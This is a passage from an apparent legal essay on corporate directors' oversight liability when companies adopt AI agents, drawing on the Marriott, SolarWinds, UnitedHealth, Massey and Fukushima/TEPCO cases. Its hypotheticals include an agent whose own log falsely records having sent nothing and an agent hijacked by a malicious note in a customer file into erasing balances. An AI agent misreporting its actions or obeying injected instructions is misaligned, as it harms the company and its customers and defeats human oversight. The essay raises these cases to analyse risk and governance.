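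An incident like this also makes earlier warnings more significant. McCormick held that public criticism of overdraft fees was not a red flag, but that it strengthened the inferences that could be drawn from the documents the board did see. She also held that Lee's complaint made the bulletin's importance plain. The insurer's directors could have treated the system card as background when they first read it, but not after the forty records leaked. If the agent's own log recorded that it had sent nothing, a director who remembered the card would have reason to have somebody else check.

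## SolarWinds and Marriott: technology failures without a broken law

The health insurer's directors were at risk partly because federal law protects medical records. Many AI failures would break no law. An agent might delete a company's own designs or ruin a product launch, with a large loss as the only certain result. The Delaware Court of Chancery has twice considered whether the oversight duty covers this kind of technology failure, in suits over very large cyberattacks on SolarWinds and Marriott, and the directors won both times.

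### Marriott: a breach that came with an acquisition

In November 2015 the hotel company Marriott agreed to buy a rival, Starwood, mainly for its loyalty programme. Marriott's board ranked cybersecurity as the company's greatest risk for 2016 but ordered no specific check of Starwood's cybersecurity. Five days after the companies signed the deal, Starwood disclosed that malware had infected the payment systems at 54 of its hotels. The $13 billion purchase closed in September 2016.

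The following February, Marriott's chief information officer told the board that Starwood had not required its hotels to replace card numbers with meaningless codes or to meet the card industry's security standard. He said work on the codes would start immediately. The full board next heard about the subject a year later. In September 2018 an alert led investigators to malware on Starwood's system, and by November they knew that intruders had been inside since 2014. The intruders had gained access to the records of up to 500 million guests, including passport numbers and card details.

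A pension fund for St. Louis firefighters sued Marriott's directors. Will (2021) dismissed the suit, *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*, at the pleading stage, three years before she decided *TransUnion*.

The fund's claim that the board should have checked Starwood's security before buying it came too late. Delaware allows three years for such claims, and the fund sued about ten weeks after that period ended. The same limit could matter to a company that adopts AI, since a rare disaster may happen more than three years after adoption. If a company adopts a model in 2026 and the model ruins it in 2030, shareholders may be able to sue only over how the board monitored the model, not over the decision to adopt it.

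The fund mainly argued that the directors had ignored red flags after the purchase. Will answered that the reports the directors received described weak security, not illegal conduct. Card companies impose their security standard by contract, so failing to meet it breaks no law. The Federal Trade Commission does require "reasonable" security, but the complaint did not show that the directors knew Marriott fell short.

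Britain's data regulator had fined Marriott £18.4 million for violating the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. That was not enough to support the claim against the directors, because nothing suggested that they had knowingly allowed the violation. The fund also cited the laws of 31 states and territories on notifying people of a breach, and complained that Marriott had taken 83 days to do so. But it did not allege that anyone had told the directors about those laws. Marriott also learned only on 19 November that the intruders had reached personal data, and it announced the breach eleven days later.

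A shareholder must therefore show that the directors knew the company was breaking the law, and a regulator's finding that it did is not enough. Will also noted that Marriott was "the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator". She wrote that corporate governance must evolve as cybersecurity law develops, but a growing risk does not lower the standard for bad faith.

### SolarWinds: an attack through a supplier's updates

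SolarWinds sells software that organisations use to manage their computer networks. Its main product, Orion, needs access to the customer's systems to work. According to the complaint, Russian hackers got into the system on which SolarWinds built Orion, perhaps as early as January 2019, and hid malicious code in Orion's updates. Customers installed the updates, and the attack affected up to 18,000 of them, including the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. After SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020, its shares lost almost 40% of their value.

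A company that adopts frontier AI is in much the same position as SolarWinds's customers, because it gives a supplier's product access to its systems and has to trust what the supplier sends. However, the suit concerned SolarWinds's own directors, not those of its customers.

SolarWinds' directors had a poor record of overseeing cybersecurity. A board committee heard one briefing on it, in February 2019, and a follow-up tentatively scheduled for the next January never took place. The full board did not discuss cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock-market listing and the discovery of the attack. For at least two years the company used the password "solarwinds123", until an outsider emailed its technical staff about it.

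Glasscock, who had left the question of business risk open in *Goldman Sachs*, dismissed the suit in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2022). He accepted that cybersecurity is mission-critical for companies that provide software online. But the board had assigned cybersecurity to two working committees, and one of them had discussed it. He concluded that the company had a reporting system, though a "subpar" one. He called the password "farcical", but nobody had told the directors about it, so they could not have ignored it in bad faith.

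In *Giuliano*, by contrast, the claim that Teligent's board had no reporting system went ahead. A single briefing helped SolarWinds's directors avoid that result, but the larger difference is that Teligent was allegedly breaking the FDA's rules, whereas Glasscock found no credible allegation that SolarWinds had broken any law.

### Why the broken law matters, and what remains open

Glasscock wrote that oversight claims had historically been viable only "in connection with the corporation's violation of positive law" (the statutes and regulations in force). To identify such a law, the shareholders cited SEC guidance from 2018, but it dealt with what companies must disclose about cybersecurity, not how they must protect themselves. They also cited a New York Stock Exchange guide, but did not claim it was binding.

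He had two reasons for caution. A shareholder must connect the board to the disaster, which is easier when the company itself did wrong than when a criminal attacked it. And when no legal standard applies, how much a company spends on keeping criminals out is a business judgment of the kind Chandler had refused to review in *Citigroup*.

But Glasscock did not rule that a broken law is always necessary for liability. He could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors would be liable for bad faith over a business risk. He also left open whether a crime by outsiders can ever be connected closely enough with the board to make directors liable. He assumed, without deciding, that directors have a known duty to act on cybersecurity.

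The shareholders appealed, and in May 2023 three justices of the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal for the reasons Glasscock had given. Their one-paragraph order, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023), therefore did not settle the questions he had left open.

There is a good argument that the duty should extend to at least some disasters in which no law is broken. Glasscock set out the three forms of bad faith that Delaware recognises: acting for a purpose other than the company's interests, intending to break the law, and deliberately ignoring a known duty to act. Only the second involves a broken law. If directors learned that an agent could erase all the company's records tomorrow and that nobody was monitoring it, but chose to do nothing, that would look like disloyalty whether or not a statute required backups. Requiring a broken law also gives directors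 the most protection in the areas legislators have been slowest to regulate, which include much of the use of frontier AI.

The argument against dropping the requirement of a broken law is that almost any loss can be described afterwards as a risk the board should have watched more closely. A statute gives the judge a standard that someone else wrote before the loss. I expect courts to keep the requirement in ordinary cases and to reserve any exception for directors as indifferent as these.

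If an outsider hijacks a company's AI agent with hidden instructions, the company is a victim, as Marriott was. If the agent does the damage unprompted, the company may be unable to call itself a victim, because there is no criminal to blame and the company chose the agent and decided what it could access. The board is then closer to the harm, but that does not establish that the company broke a law.

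### UnitedHealth: a complaint built on broken laws

The shareholders suing the directors of UnitedHealth, which owns the largest American health insurer, cite a law for nearly every failure they allege. The plaintiffs are Rhode Island's public pension system and Länsförsäkringar, a Swedish asset manager. They filed an amended complaint in a Minnesota federal court on 7 August 2026, expanding a suit from 2024. UnitedHealth is a Delaware company, so Delaware law governs its directors' duties.

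Two of the allegations concern technology. The first is about Change Healthcare, a payments and records business that UnitedHealth bought for $13 billion. In February 2024 a ransomware attack on it exposed the data of 190 million Americans and cost the company more than $2 billion. The *Verified Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), from Cohen Milstein, the law firm representing Rhode Island, alleges that the board gave data security a low priority despite clear duties under HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy. One former employee said the company had switched to security software that the employee thought was weaker, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Investors renew fight against UnitedHealth, claiming $237M in insider stock sales*.

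The second allegation is about an algorithm that predicted how long patients would need rehabilitation. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for elderly and disabled members' care "in lockstep" with the predictions. The complaint also alleges that members who appealed won 99.7% of the time and that the company's leaders were counting on most members never appealing.

The algorithm claim looks stronger than the cyberattack claim because no outsider made UnitedHealth deny anyone care. In the cyberattack, the company was a victim, as Marriott was, and its choice of weaker software is evidence of poor security more than of known illegality. For both claims, the shareholders must still show what the directors knew. They allege that the board learned of government findings and press investigations as they appeared and did nothing, but many of the details are blacked out in the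 public version of the complaint.

Tozzi and Voreacos (2026), in *UnitedHealth Investor Suit Alleges Security, Governance Lapses*, report that UnitedHealth declined to comment on the allegations. The company has said it took about two dozen actions after reviews it sponsored found problems. If the directors were responsible for those actions, they will argue that they responded to the problems.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the amended complaint. In a separate suit, the Californian pension fund CalPERS accuses UnitedHealth of misleading investors. On 30 September Judge Jeffrey Bryan dismissed the claims over 43 of 48 statements, including those about inflated Medicare billing, and let the rest proceed, as Claims Journal's *Judge Rules UnitedHealth Must Face Shareholder Suit by CalPERS* (2026) reports. That ruling does not decide whether the directors breached their duties to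 the company.

### Massey: breaking the law for profit

The accusation that UnitedHealth's leaders bet on patients not appealing also involves a rule separate from the oversight duty. Under that rule, directors may not knowingly have the company break the law, even if that would be profitable.

The usual authority is *In re Massey Energy Co.* (2011), which followed an explosion that killed 29 miners at Massey's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia in April 2010. Another mining company then agreed to buy Massey, and shareholders asked the Court of Chancery to stop the sale because it would probably end their derivative suit over the company's safety violations. Strine, who was not yet chief justice, let the sale go ahead but thought the claims strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. In the Marriott case, Will quotes Strine's reasoning that directors cannot be loyal to a company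 while "knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law". The sale ended the shareholders' right to sue on Massey's behalf, so no court ever tried the claims against the directors.

A board may weigh a possible disaster against the expected savings, but it may not choose an illegal practice because it earns $25 million and the fine is only $10 million. Neither the business judgment rule nor an exculpation clause protects directors who make that choice.

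### Laws that turn an AI risk into a legal risk

A board therefore needs to know which of its uses of AI are regulated by law. The EU's AI Act is the broadest such law. An adopter is a "deployer" under the Act, which can apply to an American company if the AI's output is used in the EU.

Most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk systems, which include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. The deployer must:

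- follow the supplier's instructions and give competent, trained people the authority to oversee the system;
- monitor it, suspend its use if it poses a serious risk, and report serious incidents;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell workers before using such a system in the workplace, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaching them is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since February 2025 the act has banned companies from using AI to infer their employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and since August 2026 it has required them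 to disclose deepfakes they publish.

Under one provision, a company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants can count as the provider of a high-risk system and take on the heavier duties of a developer.

The act binds the company, whereas some other European rules bind its management directly. Violating the act could still matter in a Delaware suit. In *Marriott*, Will rejected the British fine because the directors had not knowingly allowed the violation, not because the fine was foreign.

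The United States has no equivalent general law, but narrower rules already cover common uses:

| Rule | What an adopter must do | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans within Medicare | Decide whether care is medically necessary from the individual patient's circumstances | Since January 2024 |
| Regulation B, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Give an applicant who is refused credit the specific main reasons, or explain how to get them, even if a model made the decision | Long before modern AI |
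| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Avoid AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, and tell workers about its use | Since January 2026 |

### The same failure, with and without a violation

Suppose a Medicare Advantage insurer uses a model to predict how many days of rehabilitation each patient needs. The predictions are always too low, by four days on average. Patients go home early, some of them fall, and the insurer pays $60 million for their hospital readmissions.

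In one version, a clinician reads every patient's file and treats the model's prediction as one piece of evidence, but the clinicians trust the model too much and miss its errors. The insurer has followed the Medicare rule, and the $60 million is a business loss. A shareholder would face the same difficulty as the plaintiffs in *Citigroup* and *SolarWinds*, even if the directors had known that the model was imperfect.

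In the other version, the insurer stops paying on the predicted day without anyone reading the patient's file. The same patients go home on the same days, and the hospital bills are the same, but the insurer has now broken the rule. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare issued guidance telling insurers that they could use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient would stay, but could not end care based on the prediction alone.

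If the directors never heard about this, a shareholder could argue, as in the Blue Bell case, that they had no system for reporting on a central compliance risk. If the compliance officer told them, they had a red flag that their own company was breaking the law. If they also learned that clinicians would cost $25 million a year, estimated the likely penalties at $10 million, and left the model in charge, they would have done what *Massey* forbids and could owe the company damages despite an exculpation clause.

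In a harder case between the two versions, the insurer employs clinicians but gives them ninety seconds a file, and they accept 99% of the model's dates. A lawyer who knows these facts advises the board that the review is adequate. Directors who honestly rely on that advice are in a position close to that of TransUnion's directors, even if a court later disagrees with the lawyer. The comparison fails if the directors know that the clinicians are there only for show.

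## Fukushima: a published forecast of a rare disaster

A board worried about an AI catastrophe can rely only on other people's forecasts, whereas the Medicare insurer's directors could learn from hospital bills how often their model was wrong. Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Its directors had an official forecast that large tsunamis could strike a coast where nobody had recorded an earthquake of the kind that causes them. The company put off acting on the forecast, and in March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant. Two Japanese courts have since disagreed about whether the forecast obliged the directors to act.

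Japanese directors can owe damages for carelessness, so TEPCO's shareholders did not have to prove the bad faith that Delaware law usually requires. Despite this difference, the case is useful here because it shows how judges decide whether a forecast is reliable enough to create a duty.

### The forecast and the 15.7-metre wave

In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a Japanese government body, published an assessment of the Japan Trench, which runs along the Pacific floor off the country's east coast. Its seismologists estimated about a 20% chance, over thirty years, of a magnitude-8 earthquake of a type that causes large tsunamis. They based this on the three such earthquakes they knew of in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, or one every 133 years. None of the three had happened off Fukushima, but the seismologists thought the trench had much the same structure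 from north to south, so the next one could happen anywhere along it. They put the chance for any particular 200-kilometre stretch at about 6%.

Officials at the Cabinet Office thought the evidence for the forecast was too thin to justify heavy spending and would have preferred the Headquarters not to publish it. They had a sentence added to the preface warning readers that the figures contained errors. In 2003 the Headquarters graded the reliability of its forecasts from A to D, and gave this one a C, meaning "somewhat low", for both the location and the probability.

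TEPCO designed its defences using a method the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published five months before the forecast. The method did not include such an earthquake off Fukushima, and TEPCO prepared for waves of up to 5.7 metres. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground ten metres above the sea, with their power equipment on the ground floor or in the basement.

The nuclear regulator asked TEPCO in August 2002 to calculate what tsunami the forecast implied. According to the Tokyo High Court's judgment, on the Courts of Japan website, a TEPCO engineer resisted for about forty minutes. The company then proposed to deal with the forecast in longer-term research, and the regulator did not object. TEPCO made the calculation only in 2008, for a safety review. It assumed that an earthquake like the one in 1896 struck off Fukushima in the most damaging position, and found that the water could reach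 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site.

On 10 June 2008, engineers explained this to Sakae Muto, who had just become a managing director. They said the forecast gave no clear grounds for its conclusion, but that it could not be ruled out scientifically and a member of the regulator's review panel insisted on it. A wall alone would have to be ten metres high to keep the water out. At the end of July, Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast first, which would take about three years. The engineers stopped planning the defences.

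The engineers then wrote a paper for a meeting with other electricity companies. It supported the study, but said TEPCO should take whatever measures it could in the meantime. When the tsunami struck on 11 March 2011, TEPCO had built nothing to deal with water rising above the plant's ten-metre ground level. The water cut off power to the reactors' cooling systems, and the reactors melted down and released large amounts of radioactive material.

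### The District Court: 13 trillion yen

Shareholders brought a derivative suit in 2012 and won ten years later, after 62 court sessions, according to *The TEPCO Shareholders' Lawsuit* by their lawyer Kaido. The Tokyo District Court ordered four former directors to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen (Courts of Japan, 2022), then about $97 billion. Compensation for victims made up 7.1 trillion yen of this, decontamination 4.6 trillion, and work at the wrecked plant 1.6 trillion.

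The four were Muto, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, the former president Masataka Shimizu and another former vice-president, Ichiro Takekuro. The court found that a fifth director, Akio Komori, had also breached his duty, but only from about July 2010. By then it was probably too late to prevent the accident, so he owed no damages.

The District Court considered the forecast a credible warning, despite the C grade and disagreement among seismologists. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), it found that the four had put off decisions when they should have acted, and that a nuclear accident "could lead to the collapse of our nation". A danger on that scale called for more care than the law ordinarily demands. The court also found that TEPCO could have prevented the disaster with construction work that included making the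 reactor buildings watertight, according to ABC News' *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (2022).

### The High Court: reliable enough to close the plant?

On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the award. The shareholders had to show only that the directors could have foreseen a wave rising slightly above the site's ground level of ten metres, since even that might have cut off the power. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) implies a harder test, because it sums up the decision as a finding that nobody could have foreseen a wave of up to 15 metres.

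The shareholders lost because the court required the forecast to be reliable enough to justify shutting the plant, even to people who cared more about the supply of electricity than about the risk of an accident. It reasoned that if the directors had good reason to expect such a wave at any time, they could not have kept the reactors running for years while builders worked on the defences.

A shutdown would have been very expensive. The same calculation showed water reaching the reactor buildings at TEPCO's neighbouring plant, Fukushima Daini, so that plant would have had to close too. The two plants together produced about 23% of the electricity used in TEPCO's area. Fuel for the replacement power stations cost 6.9 to 11.2 yen per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 yen for nuclear fuel.

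The forecast did not meet that standard. The High Court accepted that leading seismologists had written it and that nuclear operators should respect it. But the court gave weight to the C grade, the Cabinet Office's sentence in the preface and the lack of supporting evidence beyond the trench's similar structure. The national disaster-prevention council and the prefecture of Fukushima had also left the forecast out of their planning.

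The court also drew on two polls of seismologists. In 2004 six seismologists gave, on average, 60% of their confidence to the forecast's view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and 40% to the view that it would happen only where one had happened before. In 2008 eight experts gave 39% to the forecast's view, 29% to a milder version with smaller earthquakes in the south, and 33% to the view that earthquakes would recur in the same places. The shareholders cited these figures in support of the forecast, but the court treated them as evidence of serious doubt about it.

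### What the directors knew, and what they could have done

The District Court held that all five directors could have recognised the danger. The High Court held that even Muto, who knew the most, had no reason to think it urgent. The engineers who briefed him did not consider it urgent either. They wanted to use the forecast mainly because they expected the regulator's reviewers to demand it. None of the academics or other electricity companies who later heard Muto's plan objected to it, though one academic told TEPCO that it would need positive evidence to ignore the forecast.

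Katsumata and Shimizu had less information. At a meeting they both attended in February 2009, a manager mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible, and nobody asked him why. The High Court took the remark to mean that the company was still working on the figure, and held that the other directors had no duty to know more than Muto did.

The shareholders also claimed, as in the case against Blue Bell's board, that the directors had failed to set up a proper system for managing risk. The court dismissed this claim in a few lines, partly because the shareholders had not described the system they wanted. Given the silence after the manager's remark, they might have asked, for example, for a rule that any estimate above the height of the site must go to the full board in writing.

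The courts also disagreed about precautions. The shareholders argued that TEPCO could have made the buildings watertight in about two years. The High Court answered that engineers before 2011 tried to keep the sea off the site altogether and would not have relied on watertight buildings alone against water three to five metres deep. The plant would also have been at risk during the work.

Japan Atomic Power had done some of this work at its nuclear plant in Tokai, farther down the coast, which the forecast implied would also flood. It built an embankment from soil left over from other construction and fitted flood doors and shutters, finishing in September 2009. The High Court discounted this example because the doors were not properly watertight and the company had not been convinced that a large wave was coming. But those facts also make it a good example of a partial precaution, since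 the company did what it could at low cost without waiting to be convinced.

The High Court's reasoning has the odd result that a graver danger can require less of directors. The court reasoned that a nuclear accident would be so terrible that only a shutdown would do, and that a shutdown was so expensive that the evidence for it had to be very strong. Because the evidence was not strong enough, the directors had no duty to take even a cheaper step. The court's doubt about whether watertight buildings would have worked was a better argument, but it concerns whether the directors' inaction caused the loss, not whether they should have responded to the forecast.

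A precaution can also fail because it fits the forecast too closely. In a separate case about the state's liability, the government argued that a sea wall based on the forecast would have stood on the south side and would not have stopped the actual tsunami, because the waves came from a different direction, according to CNIC's *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees*. That is an argument for putting emergency power on higher ground, which protects it from waves from any direction. The shareholders also wanted this, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

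### The appeal, and the argument about deterrence

The shareholders have appealed to Japan's Supreme Court, which does not appear to have ruled yet. In March 2025 the same court upheld the acquittal of Muto and Takekuro on criminal charges. The law professor Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, quotes the court's finding that the forecast did not show a "realistic possibility of a giant tsunami". This finding is a bad sign for the shareholders, but it does not settle their case, because a civil claim needs less proof.

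Hamabe prefers the District Court's ruling. He thinks that the High Court excuses directors who know of a serious danger as long as it is not imminent, and that the defendants "went out of their way to find alternative expert opinions" to justify delay and save money. The High Court's account of what Muto did is mostly the same, but the court found that he wanted to check a doubtful forecast before spending heavily on it.

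*TEPCO Derivative Suit on Fukushima Nuclear Accident and the Expansion of Caremark* (2024) warns that personal liability far beyond any insurance could deter directors from taking sensible risks. Hamabe doubts that directors in general would react that way. The warning seems a stronger objection to the size of the $97 billion award than to the duty itself, since no director has that much money and a much smaller sum would deter one just as well.

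The High Court expected the law to become stricter for nuclear companies. It wrote that, after Fukushima, courts should require less specific foresight before finding nuclear directors liable, because scientists are unlikely to predict the size and date of a tsunami much better than before. A warning of the same quality could therefore lead to a different verdict in a future case.

In Delaware, the suit would probably have failed even if the court had trusted the forecast. Muto responded to the warning by ordering a study, and in the second Boeing case Zurn counted even a poor response as a response. Shareholders would have needed evidence that Muto ordered the study to avoid work he knew he had a duty to do. That would have resembled the Regions case, in which directors allegedly kept charging fees they had been told were illegal.

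### What a precaution is worth

A board has to decide how much to spend on precautions, a question neither court had to answer about TEPCO. It can start from the average yearly loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance of it happening in a given year.

Suppose a payments company uses AI agents to update its customers' balances. The worst failure would corrupt millions of accounts and cost $2 billion. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the average loss is $2 million a year. Having employees approve unusual batches of changes would halve the chance, so it would save $1 million a year on average and be worth up to that much. The answer depends heavily on the estimated chance:

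| Yearly chance of the failure | Average loss a year | Most it is worth paying each year to halve the chance | Chance of at least one failure in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $20 million | $10 million | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 million | $1 million | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 0.03% |

If the approvals cost $300,000 a year, they are well worth the money at the first two estimates but not at the third. The board only needs to decide whether the chance is above about 1 in 3,300, the point at which the approvals pay for themselves. Directors may be able to agree on that even if they cannot agree on an exact number.

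TEPCO's own estimates show how unstable such figures are. In 2004 its engineering consultants estimated that the yearly chance of a ten-metre tsunami at one of the reactors was slightly under 1 in 100,000. Their next analysis raised this to slightly under 1 in 10,000, but TEPCO received it only in late March 2011, after the accident. With a loss of 13.3 trillion yen, the average yearly loss rises from roughly 130 million yen to 1.3 billion, so the second estimate would have justified about ten times as much spending on precautions.

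Directors should also account for a risk that experts disagree about. If the payments company's directors find all three estimates in the table equally believable, they should use the average, about a 1 in 270 chance. The average loss is then $7.3 million a year, nearly all of it from the most pessimistic estimate. Although a court deciding whether a forecast is reliable enough must answer yes or no, a board can give a doubtful forecast partial weight and spend accordingly.

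The average is misleading when a single loss would end the company. Suppose the payments company is worth $1.5 billion, and the agents save it $5 million a year. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, the savings easily exceed the average loss of $2 million. An insurer covering a thousand such companies could rely on that average, because it would expect about one disaster a year and could pay for it from the other companies' premiums. The payments company can't spread its loss in this way. If the failure comes in the third year, the company will have saved at most $15 million before the loss ends it.

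The directors need to ask first whether the company could survive the failure. If not, they could limit the agents to a tenth of the accounts, even if the average loss alone would not justify the inconvenience, so that the worst failure would cost around $200 million. According to Hamabe, TEPCO would probably have gone bankrupt without government support.

Allen's argument about diversified investors supports the opposite conclusion. Like the insurer, these investors spread their risk, so they may want each company to decide based on the average outcome. But if a thousand companies run their agents on the same model, one flaw could ruin many of them in the same week.

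### Tsunami forecasts and forecasts about AI

Estimates of AI catastrophe are weaker than the 2002 forecast in most of the ways that mattered to the High Court:

| | The 2002 tsunami forecast | Estimates of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A government research body | Developers, their staff and outside researchers |
| Method | Three earthquakes in 400 years, and an assumption about the sea floor | Mostly personal judgement, with no past catastrophe to count |
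| Expert disagreement | Six seismologists leaned 60 to 40 towards the forecast | From almost no risk to 25% or more |
| Detail | A type of earthquake and a stretch of coast | Often no mechanism, place or date |
| Cheap partial precautions | Flood doors, generators on higher ground | Limits on access, human approval, offline backups |

The chief executive of Anthropic has put the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at between 10% and 25%. TEPCO's engineers used the tsunami forecast to calculate how deep the water would be at the reactors, but a payments company cannot make a comparable calculation from the AI estimate. A court that found the tsunami forecast too weak would be unlikely to find this estimate strong enough to oblige a customer to stop using AI.

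But the High Court demanded strong evidence because the response it had in mind, closing two power stations, was expensive. Much weaker evidence should be enough to require a precaution that costs little, so the court's reasoning can also count against directors. The payments company does not need a reliable forecast to justify keeping a copy of its accounts where no agent can reach it, because the copy would be useful whether an agent, a hacker or an employee's mistake corrupted the originals.

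An AI adopter's directors would find it harder to use the TEPCO directors' other main defence, that nobody thought the danger urgent. Before 2011, TEPCO's engineers, the academics and the regulator's staff all saw no urgency. Some people who build frontier AI say publicly that serious harm may be only months away. Even if those people are wrong, the adopter's directors could not say that no expert had sounded worried.

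A general forecast also becomes much more important once the company applies it to its own site. The 2002 assessment covered a long stretch of coast, but the 2008 calculation showed that water could stand more than five metres deep beside TEPCO's own reactors. A company that adopts AI can get similarly specific evidence by testing its own systems. Suppose the payments company's security staff show that a malicious note in a customer's file can make an agent erase two million balances. They tell the chief technology officer, who asks the developer to study the problem and leaves the agents running with the same access. He is in much the same position as Muto, except that he could remove the agents' access in an afternoon. A court that excused Muto because the alternative was a shutdown would have less reason to excuse the technology officer.

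### TEPCO ran the plant

The most important difference is that TEPCO operated the source of the danger, while an adopter buys a service. TEPCO decided where the generators stood and how high the walls were. Japanese law gave it primary responsibility for the plant's safety and made it pay for nuclear damage even if it was not at fault. An adopter cannot retrain the model or inspect most of how it works. If a shareholder says the adopter's directors should have made the model safer, they can reasonably answer that this was the developer's job.

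The answer does not cover what the adopter controls. The payments company did not design the agent, but it decided to let the agent change balances without anyone's approval, just as TEPCO did not cause the earthquake but kept its power equipment in the basement. The comparison is weakest for a catastrophe that begins elsewhere. If somebody uses AI to release a virus, the payments company is more like a shop near Fukushima, and its directors can only prepare the company to survive.

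An adopter can usually also stop at less cost than TEPCO could, because its customers will not lose a quarter of their electricity. It is therefore more reasonable to expect its directors to order a temporary halt. A halt would be expensive for a company that has dismissed the people who used to do the work, but a court might be reluctant to let its directors rely on a difficulty they created.

The chance of an earthquake off Fukushima hardly changed between 2008 and 2011, so a three-year study could have produced an answer that was still relevant. A three-year study of an AI model would probably outlast the model. If an adopter's directors want more research before deciding, they therefore have a stronger reason than TEPCO's directors had to take precautions while they wait, in their case by restricting what the agents can do.

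## Meta: harm that falls outside the company

TEPCO probably survived the Fukushima accident only because the government supported it. A company that causes a disaster can run out of money long before it has paid for the harm. Its shareholders lose what they invested, and other people bear the rest. A shareholder of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to rule that directors must consider harm to the wider economy, even when the company profits.

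### A $5 billion company and $100 billion of harm

Suppose a company worth $5 billion makes DNA to order for laboratories, and AI agents decide which orders are safe to fill. One bad decision could help somebody make a virus that does $100 billion of damage. The company would pay out its entire $5 billion, and the other $95 billion would fall on patients, taxpayers and other businesses.

Say the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 a year. The company could remove the danger by having biologists check the orders, at a cost of $20 million a year, but no law requires it to. Whether the check is worth the money depends on whose losses the directors count:

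| Whose losses count | Loss if it happens | Average loss a year | Is the check worth $20 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shareholders', as owners of this company only | $5 billion | $5 million | No |
| The shareholders', if they also own the rest of the stock market | $65 billion | $65 million | Yes |
| Everyone's | $100 billion | $100 million | Yes |

(The middle row assumes that $60 billion of the damage falls on other listed companies.)

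The cap on the company's loss also affects which precautions look worthwhile. Suppose a system for tracing past orders would help the authorities contain the virus sooner and cut the damage from $100 billion to $10 billion. The shareholders would gain nothing from that $90 billion reduction, because a $10 billion loss would still ruin the company. Directors who count only the company's losses have some reason to pay to prevent the disaster, but none to pay to limit the damage.

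### McRitchie's argument

James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, wanted Meta's directors to use the middle row. The Shareholder Commons, a non-profit that campaigns for diversified investors, supported his suit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024).

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster considered *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* at the pleading stage. The complaint, as he recounts it, alleged that Meta had increased its profits at everyone else's expense (Laster, 2024). McRitchie relied on news reports about internal documents that a whistleblower had disclosed. Meta's own research had found that heavier use of Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. A change to Facebook's algorithm had drawn users in but made the site "an angrier place", according to internal memos. In 2021 Meta spent $44 billion buying back its own shares, while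 the board pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety.

McRitchie reasoned that directors owe duties to shareholders, who are investors, and that sensible investors diversify. A diversified investor's returns depend mostly on the whole market, which over time follows the economy. He concluded that Meta's directors had to run the company in a way that was good for the economy. Institutions, many of which must diversify by law, held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares.

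Mark Zuckerberg, on the other hand, had about $67.6 billion in Meta shares, and special voting rights let him control the company with 13.6% of its equity. McRitchie argued that such concentrated holdings put Zuckerberg and the other directors in conflict with everyone else, so they should have to prove their decisions were fair. Unlike the shareholders whose suit over Facebook users' privacy went to trial in 2025, he did not claim that Meta itself had lost anything.

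### Why the court dismissed the suit

Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders, and he read "its shareholders" to mean people in their capacity as owners of that one corporation. No Delaware court had needed to say this outright, so Laster inferred it from what courts had done in other cases.

In a 1980s takeover fight over the cosmetics company Revlon, the board favoured a bidder who had promised to support the price of notes that Revlon had recently issued to its own shareholders. Many noteholders probably still owned shares, yet the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had breached their duty by protecting them as noteholders. Courts reviewing mergers have been just as narrow. They ask whether the target's shareholders got a fair price, and never whether those shareholders also own the buyer, although a diversified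 investor who owned both would gain through the buyer much of what it lost on the target.

Laster called McRitchie's point about harm to outsiders his strongest, but doubted that a duty to diversified investors would fix the problem. He cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that an investor with shares in every company in an industry gains if those companies all cut output and raise prices, while the public loses. Delaware was also badly placed to impose such a duty, since a company that objected could incorporate in another state. He concluded that corporate law was "the wrong tool for the job".

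Laster thinks the right tool is regulation, which Delaware supports through the rule in *Massey* against breaking the law for profit. Some economists and lawyers have argued that a company may break a law and pay the fine when the violation is worth more. Laster wrote that this "gets an F in a class on Delaware corporate law". So if a statute required biologists to check the DNA company's orders, its directors would have to pay for the check and could no longer decide by comparing $20 million with $5 million.

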